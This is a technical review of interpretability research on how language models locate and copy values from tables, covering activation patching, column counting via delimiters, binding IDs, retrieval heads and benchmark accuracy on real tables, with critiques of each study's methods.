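Zhang and colleagues generated 500 tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns, filled with words instead of numbers. One sample table lists jobs in the first column and film genres, elements, fabrics and gemstones in the others, and the model has to find the element for "director". They drew the words at random from 83 categories, so the model can't answer from memory. Each prompt starts with a small worked example, and each question contains one row header and one column header exactly as they appear in the table.

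The task in these experiments is easier in some ways than reading financial accounts. The question "By how much did operating income grow?" doesn't name a column, and the experiments don't test how a model infers from "grow" that it needs figures from two years.

| Model | Accuracy | Matching headers | Locating the column | Copying to the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | Layers 1–16 | 17–23 | 24–36 |
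| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.8% | 1–12 | 13–18 | 19–28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.0% | 1–26 | 27–46 | 47–64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.8% | 1–11 | 12–14 | 15–28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 1–12 | 13–15 | 16–32 |

How much we can conclude from the checks depends on the model's accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B fails on most of the tables, so an average over all its prompts would mostly describe failed lookups.

### How patching gives the three stages

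Zhang and colleagues found the layer boundaries by patching the residual stream. In separate experiments, they changed the column or the row named in the question and swapped states at 15 groups of tokens. In Qwen3-4B's early layers, the effect of swapping was concentrated at the question's row and column words. In layers 17 to 23 it moved to the target cell, and from layer 24 it was negligible at every position. Wang and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the attention patterns of 16 models on benchmark tables.

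"Every position" can't include the last one. The model computes its output from the state at the last token, so swapping that state after the final layer must swap the answer and give an effect score of exactly 1. The paper's appendix reports scores near 1 there for the Llama models.

The direction of patching is also unclear. The paper describes copying corrupted activations into the clean run, which is noising, but it treats a score of 1 as marking a crucial component, which is correct only for denoising. Denoising is more likely, since according to the appendix a score near 1 means the patch fully recovers the correct logit difference. If so, the maps don't show which states were necessary.

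### Matching the row

To find the heads that match rows, Zhang and colleagues scored each head by its attention from the row words in the question to the correct row header, minus its average attention to the other row headers. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads, 19 are in layers 1 to 16. Setting the outputs of these 20 row-alignment heads to zero cut accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%, while removing 20 random heads lowered it by 13.8 percentage points.

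This is the strongest result in the study, and it shows that Qwen3-4B can't do the task normally without these heads. It is less clear that the heads only match rows. If they did, removing them should mostly produce answers from the right column and the wrong row. Only 29.4% of answers were of this kind, less than a third of the errors. When random heads were removed instead, 11.0% of answers came from the wrong row, more than half of the errors in that condition (assuming the same starting accuracy). So choosing the wrong row is a common mistake whichever heads are missing, and removing the row-alignment heads also broke something else. Zero ablation may have caused part of this extra damage, and mean ablation would be a gentler test.

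Applying the same score to columns identified 20 column-alignment heads. Removing them lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, less than removing random heads did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model finds rows by matching words but finds columns mainly by position. This is plausible, but the small loss could also mean that other heads compensated for the missing ones.

They also compared the states of the words in the question with those of the headers in the table. In early layers, the most similar header was nearly always the right one, and this happened sooner for columns than for rows. But the question repeats the header word for word, and two copies of the same token have identical vectors before the first layer, so a near-perfect match in early layers is weak evidence of binding. Tokenisation could also explain why columns matched sooner. Many tokenisers use different tokens for a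 word with and without a space before it, and in the sample prompts a column header follows a space, as it does in the question, whereas a row header starts a new line.

### The order of table and question

The row-alignment score measures attention from the question to the table. The causal rule allows this attention only if the table comes first. If the question came first, every head would score zero and the choice of the top 20 would be arbitrary, which would make it hard to explain why removing them caused damage.

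As explained earlier, the effect of patching the table's cells in the Qwen models implies the opposite order. Different experiments may have used different orders, or the prompt may have had the question on both sides of the table.

The order of the question and the table determines what the middle stage can be. If the question comes first, the state at 121 could record by layer 20 that this is the requested cell. If the table comes first, that state can record "third column, operating income", but the model has to select the cell at a later token.

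In the two Llama models, the effect appeared at the question's words and then at the last token, but not at the table's cells. Zhang and colleagues infer that Llama models retrieve the value directly from the table at the last token, whereas Qwen models first mark the cell. However, any model would show the Llama pattern if the table came before the question in the prompt. The difference may therefore come from the models or from their prompts.

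### Column numbers as positions

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads that match columns by number. Their test uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method by which Qwen and Llama models encode order. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its token's position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

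For given vectors q and k, the score depends only on the distance n − m. The researchers averaged the queries for questions about each column j and the keys of the cells in each column l. They then calculated

S_jl = (R_j q̄_j) · (R_l k̄_l)

This formula uses column numbers in place of token positions. In the income statement, the header 2024 and the cell 121 would both get position 3, although they are twenty units apart in the prompt.

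The researchers selected the 20 heads with the largest difference between their scores for matching columns (j = l) and for other columns, and called them coordinate-encoding heads. A heat map of these heads' scores has a bright diagonal because a query for a column matches cells in that column best. But the researchers selected the heads for this pattern, so the map isn't independent evidence of it.

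The inserted positions could also produce the diagonal by themselves. If the averaged queries and keys were the same for every column, the scores would depend only on l − j, and any head that scores highest at a distance of zero would show a diagonal. The values for Qwen3-0.6B look much like this. They are nearly constant along each diagonal, and they fall and rise again with distance, as rotations do. The query for column 2 scores 8.6 with column 2, 1.2 with column 6 and 7.2 with column 13. In a real prompt, a head that scored columns 2 and 13 this similarly would not reliably pick out the right column.

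The location of the heads is more informative. In Qwen3-4B, 18 of the 20 are in just 7 of the model's 36 layers, layers 17 to 23, where the patching effect also reaches the cells. So the natural next experiment is to remove these heads and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong column.

The results for the other models need a different interpretation from the paper's. The paper describes an especially clean diagonal for Qwen2.5-32B, but nearly all the scores lie between about 0.10 and 0.15, a difference that changes the relative attention on two cells by about 5% at most. The Llama heads seem to favour the correct column, just as the Qwen heads do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama heads suppress columns instead of selecting them, because their scores are negative, but the softmax depends only on differences between scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the query for column 7 scores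 −3.5 with column 7 and −3.8 and −3.7 with its neighbours, so column 7 still gets the most attention.

### Counting delimiters

Probes provide separate evidence that the model represents column numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each cell's row and column from its state. The probes worked best at layer 17 in Qwen3-4B, with an R² of 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows. The predicted column number rises along each row and drops back at the line break, as a resetting counter would. The predicted row number stays roughly level within a row and increases at the next row.

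An R² of 0.954 isn't precise enough to identify a column reliably. In tables of these sizes, column numbers have a standard deviation of about 4.8, so the unexplained 4.6% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about one column. The same calculation for rows gives an error of about two rows. If the column errors followed a bell curve, rounding the probe's prediction would give the right column less than half of the time, yet the model answers 90% of the questions correctly. The errors grow with the row and column numbers, so the probe may be accurate enough for a table with three columns. Even so, the model probably contains more precise position information than a linear probe can read.

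*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines a related counting task, in which a language model works out how many characters remain in a line of text. Several attention heads contribute, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. If models count columns in a similar way, the heads together could identify a column more precisely than one linear readout of a single state.

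The timing of the probe results suggests that the count starts at the delimiters. Probes on the "|" tokens reach an R² above 0.95 in the early layers, while probes on the cells become accurate only after layer 15. To test for a causal link, Zhang and colleagues chose the 20 heads that best predicted the index at delimiters and the 20 that best predicted it at cells. They swapped columns or rows in the table, kept the question, and patched the heads' original outputs into the altered run:

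| Heads chosen by probes at | Effect for columns | Effect for rows |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 0.958 | 0.527 |
| Cells | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The paper takes this as proof that the delimiters drive the count. But it describes making all these patches at the target cell, so the experiment compares two sets of heads and doesn't compare patching delimiters with patching cells. The result would still fit the claim if the first set carries the count from the delimiter to the cell. (The paper calls these "coordinate-encoding heads" too, although it chose them differently from the heads in the diagonal test.)

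Patching results also depend on which parts of the table were swapped. If a whole column moves with its header, the correct answer stays the same, so there is little for a patch to restore. If the values move without their headers, the answer changes, but a patch might transfer the old value instead of its column number.

The simplest evidence for counting is still that extra "|" characters before the target column made Qwen3-4B much less accurate. A model that counts should also make a predictable mistake. If the bottom row of the income statement read "Operating income | | 107 | 121", its third cell would be 107, so the model should answer 107 when asked about 2024. Checking for that mistake would test the counting hypothesis better than the drop in accuracy does.

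### Shifting the column with a vector

If the model stores column numbers along a straight line, adding the right vector to a state should change the number. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the states of neighbouring column headers in layers 17 to 23. They added this column-shift vector v to the state h of a header:

h′ = h + kαv

Here k is the number of columns to move, and α sets the strength. In the income statement, adding the vector with k = 1 to the header 2023 should make it look like the header of the third column, so a question about 2023 should return 121.

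In a second version, the researchers took a separate vector for each distance, directly from headers that many columns apart. These are the effect scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Shift | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.367 | 0.361 | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.197 | 0.454 | 0.467 | 1.079 |

All the shifts push the answer in the intended direction, but most don't push it far. If the original and shifted prompts favour their own answers equally strongly, the answer changes once the score passes 0.5. Only the shift of four columns to the right scores above 0.5. A shift of one column to the right, which would turn 2023 into 2024, has the weakest effect.

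The intervention is also large. The appendix gives α as 8, so unless the researchers rescaled the vector first, moving a header by one column took eight times the average difference between neighbours. A change that big might disturb the lookup in other ways, so random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

Zhang and colleagues also added two shift vectors together and compared the sum with a single vector for the whole distance. The effects were similar, for example 1.169 for a shift of one plus a shift of three, against 1.079 for a direct shift of four. They interpret this as evidence that the columns lie along a line. However, for any three points, the step from A to B plus the step from B to C equals the step from A to C, whether or not they lie on a line. Averages of such steps over many columns nearly do the same, so much of the agreement comes from how the researchers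 calculated the vectors. A more informative result is that multiples of a single vector worked in all five models, with peak scores between 0.85 and 0.89 in the four used as checks.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) supports the idea of a grid with evidence from prose and includes the missing control. In its short passages, for instance, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the state at "Berlin" encodes both the second person and the second relation, most clearly around layer 15. Moving states along the directions for person and relation changed the models' answers as predicted. Disturbing those directions also lowered accuracy, whereas disturbing random directions had little effect.

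These passages have no "|" characters, so a model can build such a grid without them. When Dai and colleagues changed the order of later facts, the numbers still largely followed the order in which the passage had first introduced the relations. In an ordinary table, the third cell of a row also belongs to the third header, so probing can't show whether the model has encoded the cell's position in the row or its header. The experiment with extra delimiters separates the two, and its result suggests that position in the row matters a great deal in tables.

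### Copying the value to the last token

To study the final stage, Zhang and colleagues changed both the row and the column in the question and patched individual heads at the last token. In Qwen3-4B, heads with positive effects become common from layer 24 onward. Three of them also attend strongly to the target cell in more than 70% of the samples, so they are good candidates for the heads that copy the value.

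Such heads are harder to pick out in the largest model. A single head restores up to about 20% of the difference between the two answers in Qwen3-0.6B, but only up to about 0.6% in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 2,560 heads. The paper still highlights three heads in the larger model. That model may spread the copying over many heads or have backups for each one, so a search for a single lookup head could fail even though the model answers 98% of the questions correctly.

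Copying a number may also take more steps than copying a word. A Qwen model has to output 121 as three tokens, so after the first 1 it must return to the same cell for the 2 and keep track of which digit comes next.

### Several cells at once

Questions about accounts often need two or more cells. Zhang and colleagues used the same tables to ask for 2 to 11 rows of one column, or 2 to 11 columns of one row. Removing the 20 row-alignment heads cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the multi-row questions from 81.8% to 0.4%. In 38.4% of the samples, the answer changed from correct to a value from the wrong row or a repeated row header.

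The model evidently uses the same heads for single and multiple lookups. The near-total drop in multi-row accuracy is little further evidence of this, because a multi-row answer is correct only if every value is correct. If each lookup succeeds 5.2% of the time, two independent lookups both succeed only 0.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues go further and say that the model finds all the cells in parallel, within a single forward pass. The ablation can't show this, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and could find the first value in one pass and the next in a later one. Patching at the first token of the answer could show whether the model has already found the later values.

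For multi-column questions, their evidence is another diagonal pattern from the same coordinate-encoding heads, again with column numbers instead of positions. The pattern is rough in Qwen3-0.6B, where the query for column 15 scores higher with column 16 (40.4) than with column 15 (26.6).

The growth question would be a harder test of parallel lookup than a list, because a model that answers "14" straight away needs both 107 and 121 before it writes its first token.

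### Wide tables

A counter that drifts should make wide tables difficult, and the results of Ma and colleagues fit this. In tables written row by row, each doubling of the number of columns multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, while each doubling of the number of rows multiplied them by 0.80. If accuracy started at 60%, doubling the columns would lower it to 38%, and doubling the rows would lower it to 55%.

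Writing the table column by column, with each header beside its values, reversed this. Doubling the rows multiplied the odds by 0.41, and doubling the columns multiplied them by 0.71. In this layout, the model has to match positions across columns to find the row. The weakness therefore seems to affect whichever index the model has to count, rather than columns specifically.

Wider tables don't always reduce accuracy, however. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to copy the value from one column of a comma-separated table with up to 60 other columns. Its accuracy stayed at or near the maximum at most widths. The prompt gave more help than a single distant header does, because its example rows showed both the correct answer and the column that contained it. The model could learn from these rows where to look, or what kind of value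 to look for.

A model has to count very few columns to find a cell in an income statement that covers two or three years. It is more likely to miscount in a segment table with twenty columns, or in a spreadsheet that repeats each quarter for several years. Removing the columns that a question doesn't need, or repeating the header beside each value, would eliminate most of the counting.

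## How values are tied to their labels and retrieved later

Counting columns identifies the year, but the model must also keep each value tied to its label. In the income statement, "operating income" goes with 121 and "operating costs" with 329. The pairs differ from table to table, so the model's weights can't contain them. If the table comes before the question, the model has to store every pair, because the question could be about any of them. Researchers call this the binding problem. They have mostly studied it with lists of short sentences such as "Ann loves pie", but the experiments are easy to restate with line items and amounts.

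### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches matching tags, called binding IDs, to the two members of each pair. In their account, the tags are vectors added to the ordinary representations, so for pair number k

label state = f(label) + b(k)

value state = g(value) + c(k)

"Operating income" and 121 are the third pair in the statement, so they would get the tags b(3) and c(3). To answer a question about operating income, the model would retrieve the value whose tag is also numbered 3.

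They tested this on LLaMA 30B with short texts about two people and the countries they lived in. When they swapped the tags of the two countries, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar swap but estimates the tags on half of the words and tests them on the other half, so the vectors can't just encode particular words.

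Feng and Steinhardt also shifted the position encodings of the two people until they were swapped, and the answers hardly changed. However, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that binding depends on a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which items appear (their "ordering ID"). Once the state at 121 contains "third", changing the position encoding doesn't remove it.

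These early tests used few pairs. In LLaMA 13B, moving one tag close to another lowered accuracy towards 50%, which suggests that the model could make more errors on a long list if its tags lie close together.

### Looking back from the question

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses ordering IDs in stories where two characters each fill a container with a different drink. They describe a "lookback", in which the model copies the same reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token where the payload is needed. An attention head uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key, and when they match, it copies the payload to the later token.

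In the income statement, the state at 121 would contain the ordering ID of "operating income". When the question names operating income, the same ID would reach the last token and direct attention to 121. Prakash and colleagues found two lookbacks in a row. The first retrieves the answer's ordering ID, and the second uses this ID to retrieve the answer.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on Llama 3 70B that replaced the last token's state in one story with its state from another. The answer to the original story was coffee. The other story had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, and its answer was tea. Patching in layers 34 to 52 made the model answer beer, the drink in the original story that was in the same place as tea in the other. Patching after layer 56 made it answer tea. So the state first encoded the drink's place in the story and only later the drink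 itself.

The experiment used only two drinks, though, so it can't show how precisely the model represents order in a longer list. The researchers also kept only the stories for which the model answered correctly.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads do the copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them by hiding a short passage in a long irrelevant text and asking the model about it. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head is credited with copying a token if its strongest attention falls on an earlier copy of that token when the model is about to write it. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden answer's tokens that it copies this way. *DySCO* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of a model's heads typically qualify as retrieval heads.

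*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score detects only literal copying, and that the heads it selects don't transfer well between domains. The paper instead ranks heads by how much attention they send from the question to the relevant text.

For tables, a retrieval score should check that the head attended to the right cell as well as to a matching token. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a head that attends to the first digit of 107 instead of 121 still finds the matching token 1. Even with this check, the score doesn't show what directed the head to that cell.

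### Three signals that can point to different lines

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated what directs the retrieval. They distinguish three mechanisms by the information that the last token holds just before it fetches an answer:

- **Positional:** the place of the relevant group in the list, such as "third line".
- **Lexical:** the item named in the question, such as "operating income", which the model uses to find the value bound to it.
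- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer itself, which the model obtained through the item in the question.

In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they don't. With line items and amounts, one pair could look like this (the second statement doesn't need to add up):

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
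| Line 1 | Revenue: 450 | Operating costs: 450 |
| Line 2 | Operating costs: 329 | Revenue: 121 |
| Line 3 | Operating income: 121 | Operating income: 329 |
| Line 4 | Net income: 86 | Net income: 86 |
| Question | What was net income? | What was revenue? |
| Answer | 86 | 121 |

The researcher runs the second prompt, saves the last token's state just before retrieval, and patches it into the original run. The new answer shows which signal the model followed:

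| Signal in the patched state | Answer from the original statement |
|---|---|
| Positional: "line 2" | 329 |
| Lexical: "revenue" | 450 |
| Reflexive: a pointer to 121 | 121 |
| No effect | 86 |

The study covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It ran only two of its ten tasks on all nine models, but ran all ten on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B.

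In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, only about 20% of answers matched that group exactly. Many of the others followed the lexical or reflexive signal, but the rest clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated, so the 20% understates the influence of position.

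The patch deliberately puts the signals in conflict, so the result doesn't mean that the model usually fails in the middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer both signals pointed to.

The number of groups seems to matter more than the length of the text. The positional signal weakened in the middle of the list as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, and padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the longer ones changed this pattern only slightly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that a purely positional account works at the edges of a list but poorly in the middle, though it too studied Gemma 2 2B.

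### Why a causal decoder needs the reflexive signal

The model can use the lexical signal to answer "What was operating income?" The label comes before the value, so attention from the last token can find the value whose state contains "operating income".

For the question "Which item was 121?", a search for a label whose state contains 121 would find nothing, because 121 comes after the label and the causal rule keeps later tokens out of the label's state.

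The reflexive mechanism solves this by copying a pointer to later tokens. The state at 121 receives a pointer to its label. When 121 appears again in the question, its new state copies the pointer from the earlier 121. The pointer then moves to the last token, where an attention head uses it to attend to "Operating income".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention. For questions whose answer came first in its group, they stopped the item in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions the model could answer using the lexical signal, they blocked attention from the item in the question to every item in the list, in all layers, and accuracy was still 90%. The lexical signal doesn't require attention from the question back to the list, because the item is already in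 the question.

A patched pointer to 121 and a patched copy of the answer 121 would produce the same output. To tell them apart, the researchers used second prompts whose answer didn't appear in the original prompt. The model didn't give that answer when they patched the state just before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier state must therefore have held a pointer, which had no target in the original prompt.

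### Combining the signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score Yᵢ of the answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example above). N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is larger when i_P is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group.

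On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. Even giving every group the same probability scores about 0.5. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44. A version that kept all three signals but replaced the bell curve with a single spike scored 0.85, so the spread to neighbouring groups is an important part of the explanation.

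When the answer was the last item in its group, as an amount usually is in a table row, removing the lexical term lowered agreement from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92. The formula was fitted to averages over 150 patches for each combination of positions, so it could be less accurate for an individual prompt.

The balance between the signals also depends on the architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same test on 22 models. The positional signal had the largest share in all 13 models that use RoPE in every layer, reaching 65% in Qwen2.5 72B. In the other nine, which vary the position encoding between layers, the lexical or reflexive signal had the largest share. The positional share was 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

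Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in their attention and position encoding. Models that used RoPE only in layers with short-range attention relied less on position. They were better than standard RoPE models at retrieving several targets from a long text, but worse at separating similar keys. In financial accounts, they might more often confuse "operating income" with "other operating income", though the study didn't test financial labels.

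### What this predicts for a long statement

Suppose a statement has thirty lines, the question asks about line 15, and σ is 2 at that line. By the formula, the positional signal adds 88% as much to the scores of lines 14 and 16 as to the score of line 15, and 61% as much to those of lines 13 and 17. If σ were 0.5, lines 14 and 16 would get only 14% as much. A wide positional signal can therefore narrow the search to the right part of the statement, but picking the exact line also requires the label. When the label doesn't clearly identify the line, perhaps because two nearby lines are both called "Other", wrong answers should tend to come from neighbouring lines.

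This is inferred from lists of sentences, but the geometry of the model's states gives it some support. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the last token's state changes when the question is about a different fact in a list. Adding the average change to that token's state in a new list of four facts, with different names and contents, selected the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B.

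In lists of up to eight facts, the states for later facts were closer together, and facts with close neighbours were harder to select. The first fact was the easiest to select, and in most lists the last was only slightly easier than those in the middle. If the same holds for tables, models may retrieve values from the bottom row less reliably than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest.

Direct evidence about neighbouring rows is scarce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closest when they patched in lexical or reflexive pointers to items absent from the original text. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated group. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar spread in Gemma models, where removing an object from one box also lowered that object's score for nearby boxes. The spread was much weaker, if present at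 all, when the prompt included two worked examples, so it may depend on how the prompt is written.

Other studies measure errors without showing which locations the models chose instead. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) reported that accuracy varied greatly with the target's position in the table, but it did not report that models chose adjacent cells. In long documents, *MGAL* (2026) found that accuracy was lowest in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

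A model can also answer wrongly when the binding is present. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models lists of eight pairs and trained probes to read the right answer from the models' states. On questions that the models answered wrongly, the median probe accuracy was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. Some errors therefore seem to arise when the model uses the binding, although the study doesn't sort errors by distance from the right pair.

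A direct test would be to ask a model for the value in every row of a long table and count the wrong answers by their distance from the correct row. The rows would need to be in random order, because neighbouring rows in real accounts often have similar labels, and an error caused by similar labels could be mistaken for one caused by position.

### Rows, columns and the order of the prompt

This account is compatible with delimiter counting because the two describe different axes of a table. A group in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists corresponds to a row, so their positional signal indicates how far down the table an item is, whereas the delimiter count indicates how far across it is. Their tasks need no column count because the items in a group are of different kinds, so "What does Ann love?" can only refer to the food. In the income statement, 107 and 121 are both amounts for operating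 income, so the model still has to choose the year after it has found the row.

Dai and colleagues found a grid in prose, with one axis for people and another for relations. They propose that the question supplies an index for each axis, and that the two indices combine at the last token to specify a cell. A table lookup could combine a row and a column in the same way.

Researchers seem to disagree more about rows. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Qwen3-4B finds rows by matching words, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues give order a large role. But the model needs to match the label in the question to the label in the table before it can determine that operating income is on the third line. Removing the heads that match labels would therefore disrupt both the positional and lexical signals, so that experiment can't separate them. Patching between tabular versions of statements like the two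 above could distinguish the two signals.

The studies also differ in prompt order. The binding experiments put the question last, whereas the Qwen results from Zhang and colleagues imply that it came first. With the question last, Enouen and Galhotra found the same three signals in Qwen3-4B as in Llama 3.1 8B. This makes it more likely that the prompts were the reason only the Qwen models marked the requested cell first in Zhang and colleagues' study.

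## How lookup behaves and fails on real tables

The causal experiments on cell lookup used synthetic tables with a single row of headers, and each question repeated its labels word for word. Published tables often have several levels of headers, and people paraphrase the labels in their questions. Wang and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four public benchmarks: WTQ (Wikipedia tables), HiTab (tables with layered headers, many from statistical reports), AIT-QA (airlines' annual reports) and TabFact (statements to judge true or false). On the airline reports, Llama 3.1 8B answered 58% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 84%.

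Every prompt put the table before the question, so the models had to select cells at the question's tokens or later.

### Attention from layer to layer

Wang and colleagues use entropy to measure how concentrated attention is within the table. For each token the model writes, they add up the attention of all heads in a layer and calculate the share Pⱼ that goes to each table token j:

H = −Σⱼ Pⱼ log Pⱼ

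If all the attention falls on one token, H is 0. If it spreads evenly over a table of 1,000 tokens, H is 6.9.

Attention weights leave out what a head copies. Many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens of the prompt, where the values are close to zero, a habit known as an attention sink. A second measure, the value-weighted contribution, therefore takes the length of the vector that a part S of the prompt adds to the residual stream:

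C(S) = ‖ Σⱼ Σₕ aₕⱼ xⱼ Wₕ ‖, for j in S

Here aₕⱼ is head h's attention to token j, xⱼ is the state at that token, and Wₕ combines the head's value and output matrices.

The 16 models showed a similar pattern, in which attention covers the table broadly in the first layers, narrows to a few cells in the middle layers, and then spreads out slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention is narrowest around layers 10 to 15. When the question was which nation won the most gold medals, attention in layer 14 focused on the cell "China" and the header "Gold". The table's contribution keeps growing and peaks near the last layers. The system prompt gets a lot of attention but contributes little.

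Wang and colleagues conclude that early layers scan the table, middle layers locate the relevant cells and late layers amplify them. The evidence for amplification is the weakest because it relies on the length of hidden-state vectors. Length doesn't show whether a vector points towards the right answer, and it tends to increase in later layers anyway.

### Blocking attention to the table

To test whether the pattern matters, Wang and colleagues set the attention weights on all table tokens to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. The effect of blocking the last quarter differed by model family. TAMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on tables, lost only 6.5 points when the last quarter was blocked, compared with 58.8 for the first and 56.3 for the second. The Qwen models lost heavily whichever quarter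 was blocked.

TAMA's result is hard to reconcile with the idea of amplification, because the table's contribution is largest in the late layers, where the model hardly depends on it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between families to Qwen's more evenly distributed attention, but the location of the retrieval heads suggests a more specific explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, these heads cluster in layers 19 to 27, so blocking the last quarter disables many of them. Llama 3.1 8B has one cluster at layers 14 and 15 and another near the end, so it can fetch the value earlier. This agrees with the patching results of Zhang and colleagues, where copying to the last token began halfway through Llama 3.1 8B but two thirds of the way through Qwen3-4B.

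However, masking every table token would cause a large drop in the early layers whether those layers scan the table, bind values to labels or count delimiters, so the drop doesn't show which of these they do. If masking also stops table tokens from attending to each other, the state at 121 can't pick up "operating income" from its row, and the value is never bound to its label. A more precise experiment would block only the attention from the last token to the answer cell and compare the effect with that of blocking attention to a neighbouring cell.

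### Does the answer come from the cell that gets the attention?

Wang and colleagues also examined 200 simple lookups and listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When the right cell was on the list, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. The right cell was missing from the list for 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's.

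To interpret these figures, we need to know the accuracy when the right cell was missing. If the 200 lookups were as hard as the full set of questions, that accuracy would be about 45% for Llama and 58% for Qwen. Lookups are probably easier than the average question, which would narrow the gap between accuracy with and without the right cell. The criterion is also lenient, because 20 random cells from a table with ten rows and five columns would include the right one 40% of the time, and the whole income statement would fit on the list.

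Attention in the middle layers may therefore be a useful warning sign, but it is weak evidence of how the model found its answer. Even when the right cell was on the list, Llama answered wrongly 34.4% of the time and Qwen 28.8%.

### Experts, formats and written reasoning

Some models replace each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In the three such models that Wang and colleagues tested, table tokens used the narrowest selection of experts in the middle layers, and these experts overlapped little with those used for mathematics problems. They may specialise in tables, or just in text full of delimiters and short entries. One of the three models, OLMoE, answered only 7% of WTQ questions correctly, so a model can have "table experts" and still be poor at answering questions about tables. Wang and colleagues did not test how removing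 these experts would affect performance.

HTML tables produced higher attention entropy than Markdown tables, which use "|" delimiters, but accuracy differed by only about one or two points. Entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens, and HTML adds many tags, so part of the entropy difference may be unrelated to finding cells.

An image of a table keeps the grid intact. In *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same tables as Markdown and as images. Accuracy on WTQ was 71.2% with Markdown and 81.8% with images. On two newer benchmarks, which the model is less likely to have seen in training, images raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points and 1 percentage point.

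Reasoning in writing before answering raised accuracy with Markdown tables from 57.0% to 62.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 69.8% to 82.3% in Table-R1-7B, a model trained on tables with reinforcement learning. However, Wang and colleagues found that the tokens of the final answer attended slightly less to the table in the middle and late layers than when the model answered directly. The model seems to take its answer partly from its written reasoning. If it miscopies a cell there, the error can carry over into the answer even though the correct value is still in the prompt.

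### Long tables

Lanrui Wang (not Jia Wang, first author of the 16-model study) and colleagues created the NEEDLEINATABLE benchmark, which contains 287,000 questions about 750 tables. To isolate the effect of size, they cropped tables to squares between 8 by 8 and 32 by 32 and asked for cells by row and column number. Accuracy fell as the tables grew. It was higher in the first and last rows than in the middle, even for GPT-4o.

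The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The weakness in the middle resembles the positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists, but a question about "the 14th row" also requires counting, which a question about operating income doesn't.

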